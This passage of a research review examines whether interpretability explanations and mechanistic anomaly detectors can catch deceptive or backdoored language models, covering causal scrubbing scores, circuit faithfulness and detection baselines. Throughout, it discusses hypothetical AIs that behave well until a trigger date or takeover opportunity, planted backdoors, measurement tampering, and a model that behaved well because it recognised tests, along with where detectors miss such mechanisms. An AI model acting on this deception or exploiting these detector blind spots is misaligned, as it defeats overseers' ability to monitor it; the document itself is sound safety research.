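Splitting a network into simple parts doesn't make the parts safe to ignore, either. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of checking neurons one by one for deception. Even if no single neuron can be deceptive, this check can't rule deception out, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact. Winer wants pieces that are simple and also unable to "conspire", which he makes more precise by requiring them to be independent. Redwood needs much the same from an error term.

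### Is 99.9% of the loss enough?

*vojtakovarik's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that an explanation can recover nearly all of the loss and still miss something harmful. Its example is a misaligned superintelligence that acts as a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. "It is behaving as a helpful assistant" explains 100% of the loss, but running the system would still be fatal. Since nobody can tell which inputs matter, an explanation would have to account for all of the loss on every possible input to detect such a system.

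One reply was that the share of loss explained isn't meant to reveal a dangerous model directly, since anomaly detection uses the explanation only as a baseline. This works only if the explanation refers to mechanisms. A takeover attempt would certainly depart from "it is behaving as a helpful assistant", but that explanation describes only the model's outputs, so a detector based on it would flag nothing until the outputs changed.

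The discussion also included a more direct defence of high scores. Explaining most of the loss in terms that people can understand is hard, at least for tasks where nobody could write down a good algorithm. Where people do know one, researchers need something like causal scrubbing to check that the network uses it. If they explained 99.9% of the loss and validated the explanation this way, they would probably understand almost everything interesting that training had put into the model. A deceptive model would probably use its machinery for deception on a fairly large share of inputs, so the explanation would have to include that machinery.

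The same defence came with a concession that the missing 0.1% could still be fatal. The dangerous part might also have got into the model outside ordinary training, if someone planted a backdoor or the model manipulated its own training. vojtakovarik softened the original claim, from saying that the metric is not good to saying that it is not enough for guarantees.

One weakness of this defence is its assumption that any mechanism a model uses often must affect its loss. Filan's hypothetical AI, which behaves well until day 50, checks the date on every input. The check returns "not yet" throughout training, so replacing its result with the result from another trusted input changes nothing. An explanation could therefore omit the check and still recover 100% of the loss, and someone reading that explanation for signs of deception would find none.

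A detector based on ablation could still catch this AI. On day 50, it would replace the result of the date check with one from a trusted input. The circuit would continue to behave well while the full network did not, and the detector would flag the difference. Unlike Xu's version, this detector doesn't need an explanation that includes the check, because ablation holds everything unexplained at normal values. Partial explanations may therefore be enough for detection even when they are not enough for understanding a model.

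### What this view has to show

This view depends on the remainder being unstructured on normal inputs, and a good average loss doesn't establish that. Chan and colleagues propose an adversarial test, which they credit largely to ARC. One side offers an explanation, and the other tries to add details that considerably change the estimated loss. Suppose the first side writes the interference 2x₁x₂ as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ and resamples the two halves separately. The halves then partly cancel, and the estimated loss falls from 4 to 2. The other side can bring the estimate back to 4 just by pointing out that the halves are always equal.

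If nobody can find an addition that matters, that is some evidence that the remainder has no important structure. The test isn't ready to use, though. The two sides may rewrite the network in incompatible ways, and Chan and colleagues don't know how to combine the two explanations when that happens. They also suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

Separately, the remainder must not be able to hide an anomaly. The interference in the two-variable example is as harmless as noise can be, but it moves the output by 18 on one normal input in 81. A detector that tolerates differences of up to 18 will miss any anomaly with a smaller effect, and a stricter one will raise a false alarm on at least one normal input in 81. Its developers could avoid this trade-off by explaining the noise, which here means calculating 2x₁x₂ for each input.

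## The view that no explanation is needed

Both previous positions depend on someone finding a good explanation of the network. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, wrote in an early 2024 retrospective on the method that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that interpretability research wasn't going to. If he is right, nobody will ever build a detector that needs such an explanation.

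Shlegeris's evidence came from causal scrubbing. Induction heads are attention heads that supposedly continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B … A" they predict "B". Causal scrubbing showed that they are not the simple circuit many people had described, and it gave mediocre results for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later, which Shlegeris was glad about. Few others took up the method. He thought this was partly because it is annoying to implement, and partly because it makes explanations look bad, since in his opinion they are unimpressive.

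Shlegeris had already become unsure how to interpret the scores. Two of Redwood's explanations had recovered about 20% and 50% of the loss. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether these two were mostly right with some details missing or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as telling apart two mechanisms that a model uses. Developers similarly train language models to predict text but judge them largely by whether they write well.

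In the 2024 retrospective he went further and advised researchers who work with a model's internals to stop using faithfulness scores and instead test their methods on practical tasks. One such task is detecting measurement tampering, where an AI makes the measurements look good without achieving the outcome they are meant to track.

A commenter who agreed with much of this replied that causal scrubbing had been fairly successful on toy models. For example, the commenter had used it to check an explanation of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up quite well. But a toy may have to be very small. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks, and the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC failed with a network of 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. It worked out roughly what five of the 16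 hidden neurons compute, but couldn't turn this into a good estimate of how often the network is right. (ARC's standard is stricter than causal scrubbing, since it wants to derive the network's accuracy from its weights.)

One participant in the thread also asked about unlabelled circuits, which identify the part of a model that does a task without saying what each component means. Another answered that Shlegeris probably had no strong opinion about these and meant explanations that people can fully understand. A detector doesn't need the labels, so Shlegeris's pessimism doesn't settle whether one could use an unlabelled circuit.

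### How much a useful explanation would have to cover

Shlegeris had discussed how good an explanation needs to be in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of a large language model should recover about 99% of the model's performance.

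Weak models already recover most of the loss. Suppose that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 5.0, an old model gets 2.06 and a new one gets 2.0. The old model recovers (5.0 − 2.06) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 98% of the new model's improvement over word-frequency guessing, but it has none of the new model's extra abilities. Greenblatt thought that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% would be about as capable as GPT-3.5. One that recovered 90% might cover only things like grammar, which nobody is worried about.

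Nanda found this compelling but wasn't convinced that 99% was necessary. He suspected that GPT-4 was better mainly because it got a few crucial things right rather than because it was slightly better everywhere, so an explanation might cover them without covering the rest. He also expected models to consist of many dull heuristics that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% almost impossible to reach. But he accepted that anyone hoping to rule out deception by listing all of a model's features would need something like 99.9%.

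Greenblatt was mainly concerned with people who want to inspect a model for deception. A detector uses the explanation only for comparison, so it may need a less complete one. But if the last 2% of the loss contains most of what makes a strong model strong, a detector that wrongly treats that part of the remainder as noise could raise false alarms whenever the model does something difficult.

### Leaving out the circuit

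In *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels are more hopeful about detection than Shlegeris is about explanations. Jenner starts from the premise that a detector can use a circuit whose parts have no labels.

Without the labels, there is less reason to require a circuit. A detector could instead compare activations, for example by fitting a normal distribution to those on trusted inputs. Jenner considers such methods rather unprincipled if they ignore how the network computes its output, but expects them to be strong baselines.

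Jenner imagines using a detector on a company run entirely by AIs. A human auditor checks the company, and a model learns to predict the auditor's verdict. The trusted inputs are cases that people monitored closely enough to be sure nobody tried to fool the auditor. If the model later predicts a good verdict for a different reason than it did in the trusted cases, the auditor investigates more thoroughly. The auditor doesn't have to understand either reason.

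There are also practical arguments for this approach. Erik Jenner and co-authors point out that benchmarks with known answers already exist, including planted backdoors and Redwood's measurement tampering tasks, so researchers can measure progress without deciding what counts as understanding. Researchers can also borrow methods for defending image classifiers against backdoors and adversarial examples. The group sees this approach as a complement to ARC's theoretical work and hopes it will provide tests and baselines for any algorithm ARC eventually produces.

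### Detection as a test of explanations

Jenner and co-authors think simple baselines are probably much stronger than current interpretability techniques, but that interpretability good enough to be useful should solve their detection tasks quite easily. Someone who knows how a network normally produces an answer should notice when it produces the answer differently. The detector only has to recognise a backdoor when it operates, not find its trigger by studying the network alone, which might be very hard even with good tools.

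Anomaly detection can be used to test an explanation. For example, it is difficult to judge a sparse autoencoder by looking at its features, but researchers can run the same simple detector on the raw activations and on the autoencoder's features, then compare the AUROC. If an explanation doesn't help separate two mechanisms that are known to differ, it has probably missed something important about at least one of them, unless the detector makes poor use of the explanation.

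A detector's success is weaker evidence for the explanation it uses, because a detector without an explanation may do just as well. In that case the explanation has contributed nothing to the result. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, researchers at EleutherAI report that none of the mechanistic methods they describe consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Jenner and co-authors acknowledge that their benchmarks don't measure understanding.

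Their biggest worry is that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor substitute for real cases, and that it might be hard to find out whether this is so. With backdoors, for example, experimenters train the misbehaviour into the network, whereas a scheming AI would misbehave for the first time when it detected a real opportunity. Fine-tuning a network on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it would do little about the scheming AI, which has always behaved well on that kind of data.

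Even the labels treated as known answers can be uncertain. One reader suggested using prompts that contain a specially optimised string, which makes a model answer "170" to any sum. The mechanism is clearly abnormal when 170 is wrong, but if the correct answer is 170, the model may have partly worked it out in the usual way, so it is unclear whether to label the input as anomalous.

The 2023 dialogue raised a related problem with building deceptive models to test detection tools. Models built using only ordinary training might be much easier to catch than real schemers. But if the builders may use any method, they can optimise against the tools and defeat even those that would have caught a real schemer. Jenner and co-authors propose using many benchmarks of different difficulty and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They would also attack the detectors to make the tests harder.

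### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda has since moved closer to Shlegeris's position. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announces that his team has given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tasks on current models that stand in for problems with future ones. It names Shlegeris among those who made these points earlier.

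Sparse autoencoders were one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found ways to reduce their approximation error, but couldn't say how useful a lower error was unless it reached zero. Shlegeris had the same trouble interpreting 20% and 50%. The team also noticed that larger autoencoders find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones. Some of that error evidently had structure, which is a problem for detectors that treat it as noise.

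The team learned more about autoencoders once it tried to use them for practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says that autoencoders perform worse than simple tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. His favourite example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it, which made the model less aware of being tested. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

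But these successes don't transfer directly to anomaly detection, because a probe needs examples of what it should find, and an anomalous mechanism is one that nobody has seen on trusted inputs. Nanda thinks autoencoders are quite good at suggesting explanations researchers would not have thought of, which sounds closer to anomaly detection. The pragmatic turn therefore supports testing detectors on tasks more than it supports any particular detector.

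Google DeepMind also warns against trusting the tasks too much. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception completely.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they also don't know when it will stop working. Gao thinks progress on circuits has been good. His group can explain behaviours about as complex as name completion with around six neurons and attention channels, though only in models it trained to have simple circuits. He admits that every existing technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

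### What a similarity measure assumes

Christiano also expects this view to be wrong. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that because nobody understands why neural networks work, nobody can look at a failing model's activations and tell that something has gone wrong. That is too strong as a general claim, since simple detectors catch some planted anomalies, though only by assuming something about what normal processing looks like.

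Anomaly detection requires some assumption. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that no method can learn to recognise unfamiliar data in general without a restriction on the possible detectors or some known relationship between normal and unfamiliar data. A circuit provides one kind of assumption, while a detector that compares activations without an explanation relies on the assumption that a new mechanism moves the activations further from the trusted ones than ordinary variation does.

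The trusted inputs don't determine what "further" means. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show this for detectors that flag points with a low probability density, even when the detector knows the density exactly. If somebody records a variable x as z = f(x) instead, where f is invertible, the density changes to

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose an activation x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x on trusted inputs. A value of 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and looks more normal than 0.1, which has a density of 0.2. Recording z = x² instead keeps the same information, but the density of z is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so no value looks unusual. With z = x⁴, the density is about 0.6 where x is 0.9 and 50 where x is 0.1, so 0.1 looks more normal than 0.9.

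A detector can measure deviations directly in a network's activations, but the scale of those activations is partly arbitrary. With ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, a researcher can double a neuron's output and halve the weights applied to it without affecting what the network does. This changes the straight-line distance between two sets of activations but not the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction. A non-linear change of variables would change the Mahalanobis distance too.

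Resampling ablation avoids the problem because it measures only the effect on the output. The result doesn't depend on how the activations are recorded, as long as the rest of the network reads them correctly. A detector based on a circuit therefore needs a threshold for changes in the output, but no measure of distance between activations.

The choice of measure affects how well detection works in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Mahalanobis distance on image classifiers. When they kept only the directions most useful for a particular set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. Developers who haven't seen the anomalies can't tell which directions to keep.

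Another of their results is less worrying for mechanistic anomaly detection. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537 because dogs produced almost the same features as cats. That is a failure if the goal is to notice unfamiliar animals, but a mechanistic detector would be right not to flag a dog that the network labels "cat" in the same way it usually labels cats.

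Circuits and similarity measures both depend on the trusted inputs. According to Jenner, if people can verify any input with enough effort, they may be able to collect a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it is acceptable. If they can verify only easy cases, the detector must also recognise normal behaviour on harder ones. Jenner thinks this requires something more, which could be interpretability.

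Developers can test a circuit's main claim by measuring its faithfulness on trusted inputs, although passing this test doesn't guarantee that an anomaly will use components outside the circuit. With a similarity measure, developers can use trusted inputs only to estimate the false alarm rate. They need known anomalies to test whether a large distance indicates a new mechanism, so their confidence in the detector depends on how closely those anomalies resemble the real ones.

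## How much of a model's ordinary behaviour do circuits explain?

Loss recovered is an average, so a circuit can score 90% by being slightly wrong on every input or by being exact on nine inputs in ten and useless on the tenth. A detector can allow for the first kind of error, but the score doesn't show which kind a circuit has.

Other scores distinguish a circuit with a small error on every input from one that fails on a tenth of inputs. According to a commenter on Redwood Research's causal scrubbing post, a group at Stanford rates an explanation by the largest share of inputs on which it is exactly right. The first circuit then scores 0% and the second 90%, but anomaly detection calls for the opposite ranking. Developers of a detector need to know how errors are distributed across inputs, but researchers have mostly reported averages.

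### The causal scrubbing scores

Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the average loss stays the same. Redwood tried it on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The network gets 99.99% of random strings right. According to the explanation, three of the network's six attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind. The third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before the opening parenthesis it should close.

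This claim alone recovered 93% of the loss. The score fell to 88% when the researchers also specified what the first two heads read, and to 84% when they specified the third head's input instead. All the claims together recovered 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, and the complete one combines activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run, so its errors have more chances to add up.

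The 93% is an average over all the strings, and the explanation did worse on balanced ones. The loss was 0.65 on balanced strings and 0.18 on unbalanced strings. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so the average mostly reflects the unbalanced strings, which the explanation handles better.

Redwood's other test case was induction, in a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the researchers chose passages where continuing a repeated sequence would often help predict the next token. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received their activations from a different text. The scores are shares of this 0.053 gap, so they measure only how much of the two heads' contribution the explanation covers.

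An attention head compares a "query" at the current position with "keys" at earlier positions, then copies a "value" from wherever they match. In the standard account of induction, the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on the token before it. Tested one at a time, these claims recovered 51% for queries, 90% for values and 79% for keys. Tested together, they recovered only 35%, so partial explanations that look tolerable separately can make a poor one when combined.

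The researchers then revised the explanation four times:

| Explanation | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Also allow the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Match up to three consecutive tokens instead of one | 76% |
| Leave several first-layer heads untouched | 91% |
| Make a definite claim about some of those heads again | 86% |

They accepted the final drop from 91% to 86% in return for a more specific explanation. This trade-off makes any coverage figure hard to interpret by itself. An explanation in which every component matters and no swaps are allowed recovers 100% of the loss, but it leaves a detector with nothing to flag because every mechanism is already part of the explanation.

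### A constant guess scores 87%

The full explanation of the parenthesis checker has a loss of 1.22. A program that ignores the string and always gives it a 26% chance of being balanced has a lower loss:

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

On Redwood's scale, where shuffled outputs have a loss of 4.30 and the intact network has 0.0003, this constant guess recovers

(4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 87%

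The scale is so generous because its zero point is so bad. The network is extremely confident, so shuffling its outputs makes it confidently wrong on 39% of strings. Redwood Research knew that this baseline was worse than an uninformed guess and chose it anyway, because the aim was to explain why the network makes the guesses it makes. Putting the constant guess at zero instead changes the results a great deal:

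| Explanation | Loss | Strings classified correctly | Recovered, from shuffled outputs | Recovered, from the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads make the checks | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| The same, plus what two of them read | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| The same three heads, plus what the other one reads | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| All claims together | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
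| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |

An explanation with a negative figure can still capture some of the network's behaviour. With all the claims in place, the scrubbed network classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because the swaps preserve the network's confidence, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The researchers expected that adjusting the scrubbed network's confidence would make it much better than the constant guess, but conceded that they should have included the comparison in the original results. A critic replied that others shouldn't be expected to care about such numbers without a very thorough justification.

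For anomaly detection, the scrubbed network's confident mistakes matter more than its average performance. It gives the wrong answer on almost one in five ordinary strings, while the intact network is nearly always right.

Greenblatt, who had pointed out that weak models already recover most of the loss, prefers to measure understanding by training compute. By his definition, researchers understand 90% of what training put into a model if they could use their explanation to build a model that performs as well as the original would have had it been trained with 90% of the compute. He cites an explanation of curve detectors, the parts of an image network that respond to curved lines. The explanation recovered about half of the loss, but Greenblatt thinks it probably captured well under a tenth of the information.

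A rough calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a language model's loss falls by 11% whenever its training compute increases tenfold. As in the earlier example, guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 5.0, and the finished model has a loss of 2.0. An explanation that recovers half of this improvement has a loss of 3.5, and reducing that to 2.0 takes almost five tenfold increases in compute. The explanation therefore has the same loss as a model trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. An explanation that recovers 90% has a loss of 2.3, which corresponds to about 6% of the compute.

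Greenblatt estimates that a good enough explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would also be long, at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

### Comparing circuit and network on a million pairs

Averages over a whole dataset can't show which inputs a circuit gets wrong. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full network. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small. One is the name-completion circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

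For each task they took 1,000 inputs and 1,000 reference inputs, and tested all million combinations. They ran the circuit on the input while everything outside it received activations from the reference. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities p and the circuit's probabilities q, summed over every possible next token w:

D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

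A divergence of 0 means the circuit's predictions match the network's exactly. If the network is certain of one token, D is −ln q, where q is the probability the circuit gives that token, so a D of 5.15 means q is about 0.6%.

| Task | Reference inputs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name completion | original pairing | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
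| Later year | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Later year | original pairing | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Python parameter | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python parameter | original pairing | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The table's milder figures come from pairing inputs the way researchers did when they found the circuits. For name completion, this means the reference differs from the input only in the names, not in the place or object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend letting the place and object vary too, because the published explanation of the circuit does not include them. If the explanation is right, changing them should make no difference. But the mean rises from 0.59 to 5.15 when they vary, so even typical inputs depend on something outside the circuit that responds to the rest of the sentence.

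The larger divergences apply to a detector that takes its replacement activations from arbitrary trusted inputs. To get the smaller ones, its developers would have to construct a matching reference for every new input, which is easy with sentence templates and much harder with ordinary text.

The exact size of the largest divergences is somewhat doubtful. In two of the ten worst combinations for name completion, the circuit still ranks the correct name first, yet the listed divergence is above 13. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the token the circuit ranks first must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. If the full network is nearly certain of the same token, the divergence should be below about 11. Changes in the circuit's answer are therefore firmer evidence than the divergences.

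Some of those changes are serious. Even with the original pairing, the circuit gives the wrong name in all ten of the worst cases. In one sentence, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house, and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The network outputs "Stephen", but the circuit outputs "Jacob". The circuit's main function is to avoid the repeated name, and it fails to do so on this ordinary sentence.

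The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a "kiss" or a "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may be dormant in most contexts and become active when romantic objects appear. If so, the circuit omits a normal mechanism that operates often, since these are two of the eight equally common objects in the dataset. But four of the ten worst combinations, including the very worst, involve a basketball. With only eight objects to compare, romance may not explain the poor results.

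The Python circuit tended to pick up the parameter name "file" from the reference input, although that name did not appear in the current input. Seven of its ten worst combinations shared the same reference. The later-year circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the network's in all ten of its worst cases with free pairing. Its errors were also predictable, and were largest when the current year left few valid answers, such as 1694, and the reference year left many, such as 1601.

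Checking the extremes takes more data than checking an average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many independent inputs researchers need to put an upper bound on a percentile of the divergence. About 1,300 are enough for the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, if the bound may be slightly loose. The 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a tighter bound, takes about 31,000. Tolerances like Christiano's, which could be one in a million or smaller, would require far more. For a tolerance of one in a million, if researchers take the largest of n sampled values as their bound, the chance that it is too low is 0.999999ⁿ, so they need about three million inputs to reduce that chance to 5%.

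### Bad scores that come from the metric

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme scores usually come from dividing by a number close to zero. A very bad score on one input therefore doesn't always mean that the circuit has left out something important.

One of their tasks is subject–verb agreement. They change "The books on the table" to "The book on the table" and measure how far the network's probabilities shift from plural verbs to singular ones. They then measure the same shift in the circuit. The circuit's "unfaithfulness" is

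U = |1 − circuit's shift / network's shift|

Suppose that on one input the network's shift is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21. The difference is 0.20, and U is 20. On another input, the network's shift is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.50. The difference is larger, 0.30, but U is only 0.375. Anyone who ranked inputs by U would wrongly investigate the first input before the second.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, a similarly small language model. Inputs with very high unfaithfulness usually had a shift near zero, while the plain difference between circuit and network tended to grow with the size of the shift. Scores on single inputs were also erratic. On one input, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but adding connections raised it to around 80 before it fell again.

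The variation persisted when the researchers found a separate circuit for each input. Averaging over different inputs therefore can't be its main cause.

Wu and colleagues call the variation largely benign, but their own analysis shows that the division by a small number accounts for only part of it. When the network's shift is small, its most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the minor ones contribute about as much. A circuit of fixed size then leaves out a larger share of the total.

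This argument also doesn't explain away the name-completion failures, because KL divergence isn't divided by a small shift, and a circuit that answers "Jacob" instead of "Stephen" is wrong by any measure. Wu and colleagues avoided KL divergence in their experiments because they ran into numerical problems with it. A detector should compare outputs directly instead of using a ratio. Even then, a single threshold would treat inputs with strong and weak effects differently.

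### Other wordings of the same task

Wu and colleagues see changes in wording as a much more serious problem. They took 1,000 subject–verb sentences built from several templates and found the important connections for each one. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways, they conclude that a comprehensive circuit for it may be unattainable.

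The results of Makou and colleagues showed that little overlap between circuits doesn't prove they compute different things. A stronger test is whether a circuit from one version of a task still reproduces the network's behaviour on another.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-2 small and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: name completion, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box. The versions differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit performed worse than the version's own circuit by more than chance variation would explain.

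Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object, although a person would consider these the same task. But the circuits for all three versions of sequence continuation transferred well to each other, so a change in wording doesn't always change the mechanism.

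The one-way transfers could help with detection, because they can mean that a circuit for a harder version of a task contains the circuit for an easier one. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the other way round. If developers include the difficult cases in their trusted inputs, the circuits they find may also cover the easy ones.

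A circuit can also cover several mechanisms at once. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box questions in equal parts, then extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to at least one of the two separate circuits. Rai and colleagues regard such mixing as a problem because someone interpreting the circuit might mistake two mechanisms for one. This matters less for a detector that uses an unlabelled circuit. If both mechanisms are normal, the explanation needs to include both, but nobody needs to tell them apart.

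Mixing works less well for rare mechanisms. Standard methods score each connection on every input, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. Suppose one connection has an effect of 1.0 on 2% of inputs and none on the rest, while another has an effect of 0.05 on every input. Their averages are 0.02 and 0.05, so the second ranks higher. If the first is left out, the circuit may fail completely on the 2% of inputs that need it. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging can leave such mechanisms only partly recovered. Such omissions are also the least likely to show up in an average faithfulness score.

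One proposal is to group the inputs by which connections matter on each, then find a circuit for every group. This method separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. On the remaining pairs, it was not consistently better than grouping inputs at random. The proposal also leaves open how to assign a new input to a group, which a detector would have to do before checking whether the input departs from that group's circuit.

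The figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B give some idea of how much circuits explain in models beyond GPT-2, though both models are small by current standards. The circuits contain 5% of each model's connections. The Llama circuit in the table reaches a faithfulness of only 0.60, even on the box questions it was built for. The tasks are also narrow, and researchers picked them because the models perform them reliably, so even high faithfulness on addition would leave almost everything else a language model does unexplained.

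Simpler networks don't obviously solve the problem. OpenAI has trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each task needs only a small circuit. Leo Gao's optimism about circuits is based on these models. Wu and colleagues tested some of them on two Python tasks, one of which was choosing between a single and a double quotation mark. The models still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may therefore have been reusing the same few neurons for unrelated purposes instead of learning one general method.

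### Why redundant connections go missing

Standard methods can also leave out a connection that matters on common inputs if another connection does the same job. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain this by treating circuits as combinations of three kinds of logic gate. When components A₁ and A₂ both feed into B through an AND gate, B needs both of them. In an OR gate, either is enough. In what they call an ADDER gate, each contributes separately to the total.

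Most discovery methods run the network on a normal input and replace one activation at a time with its value on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with a different name. If the output barely changes, they discard the connection carrying that activation. The reverse procedure starts from the corrupted run and restores one normal activation at a time to find the connections that recover the normal output.

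| Gate | Corrupt A₁ in a normal run | Restore A₁ in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | B stops working | No change |
| OR | No change | B works again |
| ADDER | B loses A₁'s contribution | B regains A₁'s contribution |

Corrupting activations therefore finds all of an AND gate but not all of an OR gate. How much of the OR gate it misses depends on the search method. A method that estimates each connection's effect separately will measure no effect from A₁ or A₂, and may discard both. One that removes connections in turn will discard whichever of the two it tests first and keep the other, which has then become essential.

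The result can be perfectly faithful but incomplete, like either of the two parallel circuits described earlier. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every connection into the AND and ADDER gates but only one into each OR gate. Methods that reward both faithfulness and small size therefore favour circuits that leave out the other connections into OR gates. Neither a better faithfulness score nor tests on more inputs where the retained connection works can reveal the omission.

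Combining both procedures fixes much of this. Chen and colleagues modified three discovery methods to both corrupt and restore activations, then tested them on GPT-2 small with tasks that involved completing names, predicting later years and grammatical agreement. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the usual ones with the same number of connections. But removing a combined circuit from the network damaged performance more, which suggests that fewer alternatives remained outside it. The combined circuits also varied less between runs, because the method no longer had to choose arbitrarily between equivalent connections.

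In the name-completion circuit, AND gates typically joined components with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, much like the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. This supports the idea that the missing connections are mostly spare copies of known mechanisms.

It is unclear how much of a network consists of these spare copies. Chen and colleagues found proportions of AND, OR and ADDER connections that depended heavily on the discovery method. In GPT-2 small, they found roughly equal numbers of each with one method and far more ADDER connections with another.

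## Does a more complete explanation remove false alarms?

A more complete explanation can remove some false alarms, but not all of them. Some occur because the explanation omits a mechanism that the network ordinarily uses, and researchers can fix these by finding the missing mechanism. Others occur because a new situation triggers a harmless mechanism that never operated on the trusted inputs. Even a perfect explanation of the trusted inputs can't prevent these, because it wouldn't include that mechanism.

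### Missing mechanisms

Christiano's tolerance rule flags an input if some set of reasons explains almost all of the trusted behaviour but doesn't explain that input. He assumes the explanation contains every reason. The rule can be extended to an incomplete explanation, although this extension is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose that every input uses exactly one mechanism, that all the mechanisms on the trusted inputs are normal, and that mechanism k operates on a share p_k of those inputs. The explanation covers some of the mechanisms, whose shares add up to c. A set of covered mechanisms is plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − η of the trusted inputs, where η is the tolerance. No set can account for more than c, so if η is less than 1 − c, no set qualifies and the rule gives no answer.

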